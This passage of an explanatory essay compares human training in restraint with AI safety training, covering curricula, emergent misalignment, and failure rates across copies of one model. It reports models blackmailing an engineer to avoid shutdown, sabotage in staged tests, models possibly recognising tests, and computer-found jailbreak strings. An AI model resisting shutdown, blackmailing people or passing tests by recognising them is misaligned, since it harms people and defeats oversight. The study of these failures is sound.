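This also seems to contradict the experiment in which mixed practice helped students with maths problems. Those students had been given a formula for each kind of problem, whereas the people sorting trees had to work out what mattered, which may be easier to do one garden at a time. A curriculum that moves in stages from small temptations to large ones might therefore suit people better than it suits models, which could lose the early lessons unless trainers keep repeating them. Flesch and colleagues did design a network that could learn two tasks in sequence without forgetting, so this difference isn't inevitable.

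AI trainers can also provide far more practice than trainers of people can. Dutch police officers each fired 48 practice rounds when they trained under threat, while Anthropic's first attempt to stop blackmail and sabotage used about 10,000 transcripts. AI trainers can also rewrite a model's answers before it learns from them, so the model learns the corrected version as if it had written it, which a teacher can't achieve by correcting a student's essay. This rewriting was the crucial step when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on ethical advice.

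The simulator experiments on fear may be relevant to AI agents, even though an agent has no body to protect and no career to lose. Marks and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while playing Pokémon, and that its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. A model that has learned from descriptions of frightened people may reproduce some of their mistakes, whether or not it feels anything. Models that blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down also acted as if they had something to lose.

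Training a model to be a useful assistant makes it less like a person in at least one respect. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of psychology experiments, with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses, to measure the probability that open-weight models assigned to the answers people had given. In almost every comparison, the base model, which had only learned to predict text, predicted these answers better than the same model after post-training.

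The average gap was small, with effect sizes of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for those trained to process images. But it has been growing. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction training rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models became better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture common human reasoning errors and that post-training replaces these with correct answers.

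Companies build agents from post-trained models, so these results are a reason to be more cautious about applying human findings to agents. They don't show how much more cautious, because predicting people's answers in experiments is different from reacting to temptation as people do. The gap may also be avoidable. After researchers fine-tuned a model called Centaur on some of the human data, it was better at predicting people on new tasks, with an effect size of 0.28. A more human-like agent would be easier to predict from research on people, but it wouldn't necessarily be safer, because people also steal.

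Marks and colleagues at Anthropic are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin toss. Heads meant Claude would get a simple probability problem, and tails meant it would have to plan poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, so its trained preferences had affected text it was writing as the user. Marks and colleagues also think that much more post-training could give models goals that belong to no character, though they didn't notice their theory becoming less useful in 2025.

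### Comparing the results

Children who could recite the gun-safety rule often broke it when they found a gun, whereas Claude behaved much better as an agent after training only on giving advice. But the children had learned to repeat four steps, which takes much less thought than advising someone on a hard choice. Advising and acting are also more alike for a language model, because it does both by writing text. It can also reason in writing just before it acts, while a four-year-old who finds a gun is unlikely to weigh the options first. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model trained on advice had the chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It listed five options, considered each and accepted the shutdown.

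The tests differed too. The children could pick up a gun that looked real, while the model read about an engineer who didn't exist and may have recognised that it was being tested. But Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes scenarios designed to leave models no other way to achieve their goals, whereas the children could have played with something else. Models, too, were better at recognising cautious choices between gambles than at making them.

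Detached discussion did little for ethics students' judgment, but Claude learned more from refusals that discussed ethical reasons than from refusals that mostly didn't. The contrast may largely reflect what the researchers compared. Katsarov and colleagues compared discussion with practice that was more emotional, using scores on judgment tests. Anthropic compared two sets of refusals and counted harmful acts. In both sets, the model was deciding what to do itself, which is closer to role play than to a seminar. And when philosophers measured students' behaviour after a class on the reasons for not eating meat, they found a change.

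The success of the advice training is harder to reconcile with the results of the ethics courses, because the advice training used other people's dilemmas. Detachment may matter less for a model than for a bored student, who can ignore a lesson, because training adjusts the model to every example.

Varied practice helped both people and AI models. Maths students, people timing a moving light and airline pilots did better later if their practice had been mixed or unpredictable. Models improved faster on staged temptations when trainers added unused tools and more varied instructions to their exercises. The gain for models was small, and the human experiments didn't involve temptation. Still, because the results were similar in people and models, variety is one of the safer ideas for AI trainers to borrow from human training.

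People and AI models differ most in how far training spreads. Exercising memory or learning chess didn't make people better at unrelated tasks, but training on insecure code made some models give harmful advice about other subjects. Good behaviour can spread too. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and others (2026) in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to a model's early training made the resulting assistant behave better, while descriptions of harmful AIs made it behave worse.

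The human studies measured abilities, whereas the model studies measured conduct. A fair human comparison would train people to cheat customers and test whether they became crueller in general, which no ethics committee would allow. The closest evidence comes from the schoolchildren of the 1920s, whose honesty on one kind of test was a poor guide to their honesty on another. That suggests character is less uniform in people than it sometimes appears to be in models. If Marks and colleagues are right, one reason could be that models learn partly from stories, in which villains tend to behave badly in everything they do, though nobody seems to have tested this.

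Research on people is probably a safer guide to how tests of AI agents can go wrong than to how training will change the agents. A hint during the test or a missing comparison group can distort the result for students and AI agents alike.

### Restraint that people already have

Adults who take a course in restraint have already spent decades learning it. Their parents punished them for stealing, their friends would drop them for cheating, employers can still fire them, and courts can still jail them. Police departments also turn down some applicants, and financial firms dismiss some advisers for misconduct, so a trial of working officers or advisers leaves out many of the people with the least restraint.

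A trial measures the difference between a trained and an untrained group, so its result doesn't include any restraint that both groups already had. In Chicago, for example, both groups of officers had been through the same hiring process and worked under the same rules. The difference in how often they used force estimates what the course added to that hiring process and those rules, not what the course would achieve without them.

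A trial of a course in people can't show how well it would work on AI agents that lack people's other restraints. Suppose that 100 people have a chance to steal, and that upbringing, hiring checks and fear of punishment stop 95 of them. If a course stops one of the other five, it reduces theft by 20%. Now suppose that 100 agents with none of this background would all steal. The same course might stop 20 of them if it always prevents a fifth of thefts, or only one if it works on people who were already close to resisting. It might stop none if it works by reminding people of a conscience or an employer that the agents don't have.

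Some human results suggest that training depends on such support. The soldiers in Iraq heard about ethics from the commanders who could punish them. The Liberian men changed greatly in the long run only when they received money as well as therapy. The gun-safety cartoon had no visible effect on four- and five-year-olds, who have had much less time to learn restraint than the older children who watched the police chief's video. But these groups also differed in age, circumstances and type of training, so the evidence is weak.

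Like people, language models already know about human rules before they are trained in restraint, because they learn from human writing. Claude Sonnet 4 had also had ordinary safety training before it misbehaved in Anthropic's staged tests. But models lack most of the outside pressure that people face. A court can't imprison a model, although its developer can retrain or withdraw it.

Developers also select models, by releasing versions that pass their tests. Anthropic compares a misbehaving agent to a trusted employee who turns against the company. An employer can judge an employee partly by years of real work before giving her the administrator's password, but a new model has no such record. If some versions pass only because they recognise the tests, selecting by those tests would favour them.

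### Small failure rates and many copies

A failure rate that would be excellent in a person may be far too high for an AI agent, because one model can do the work of thousands of people. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of misusing a password each time it finds one. If it finds 1,000 passwords and each decision is independent of the others, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 1 − 0.368 = 0.632

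or about 63%. A bookkeeper who had one good chance to embezzle every month, and the same failure rate, would have 480 chances in a 40-year career. The probability that she would steal at least once is about 38%, and even then only her own employer would suffer. If the agent works for 1,000 firms and finds one password a month at each, it reaches 63% in the first month.

For an AI agent to have less than a 1% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 opportunities, its failure rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Testers would need roughly 300,000 independent tests without a failure to be reasonably confident of that rate. No human trial described here came close to measuring a rate that low, and trainers of people seldom need to.

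The calculation assumes each decision is independent, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. They share the same weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others. For example, a software update might put the same password in the same log file at all 1,000 firms on the same day.

The table compares three possibilities. In each, a single copy has a 0.1% chance of failing, and the average number of failures across the 1,000 firms is one.

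| How the copies behave | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 63% | 1.6 |
| There is a 1% chance that the update contains misleading text, which makes each copy fail 10% of the time | 1% | 100 |
| All copies make the same decision | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Shared weights therefore make it less likely that at least one firm will have a failure, but more likely that many firms will fail at once. This may not matter much if the harm at each firm is small and easy to repair. But if 100 firms lose control of their servers on the same day, the damage could be far worse than from 100 separate incidents over several years. Real copies probably behave similarly but not identically, since models sometimes act differently when they face the same situation twice.

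Attackers can make this worse by searching for inputs that mislead a model. Marks and colleagues describe seemingly nonsensical strings, found by computer search, that make models comply with harmful requests. Someone who finds a string that works on one copy of a model can try it on every other copy, whereas a con man has to persuade each bookkeeper separately.

Because all copies of an agent share the same weights, a fault that testers find in one copy probably exists in all of them, and the developer can correct it everywhere by replacing the model. But if the fault appears only when the log file contains a certain kind of text, even 300,000 tests without that text won't reveal it.
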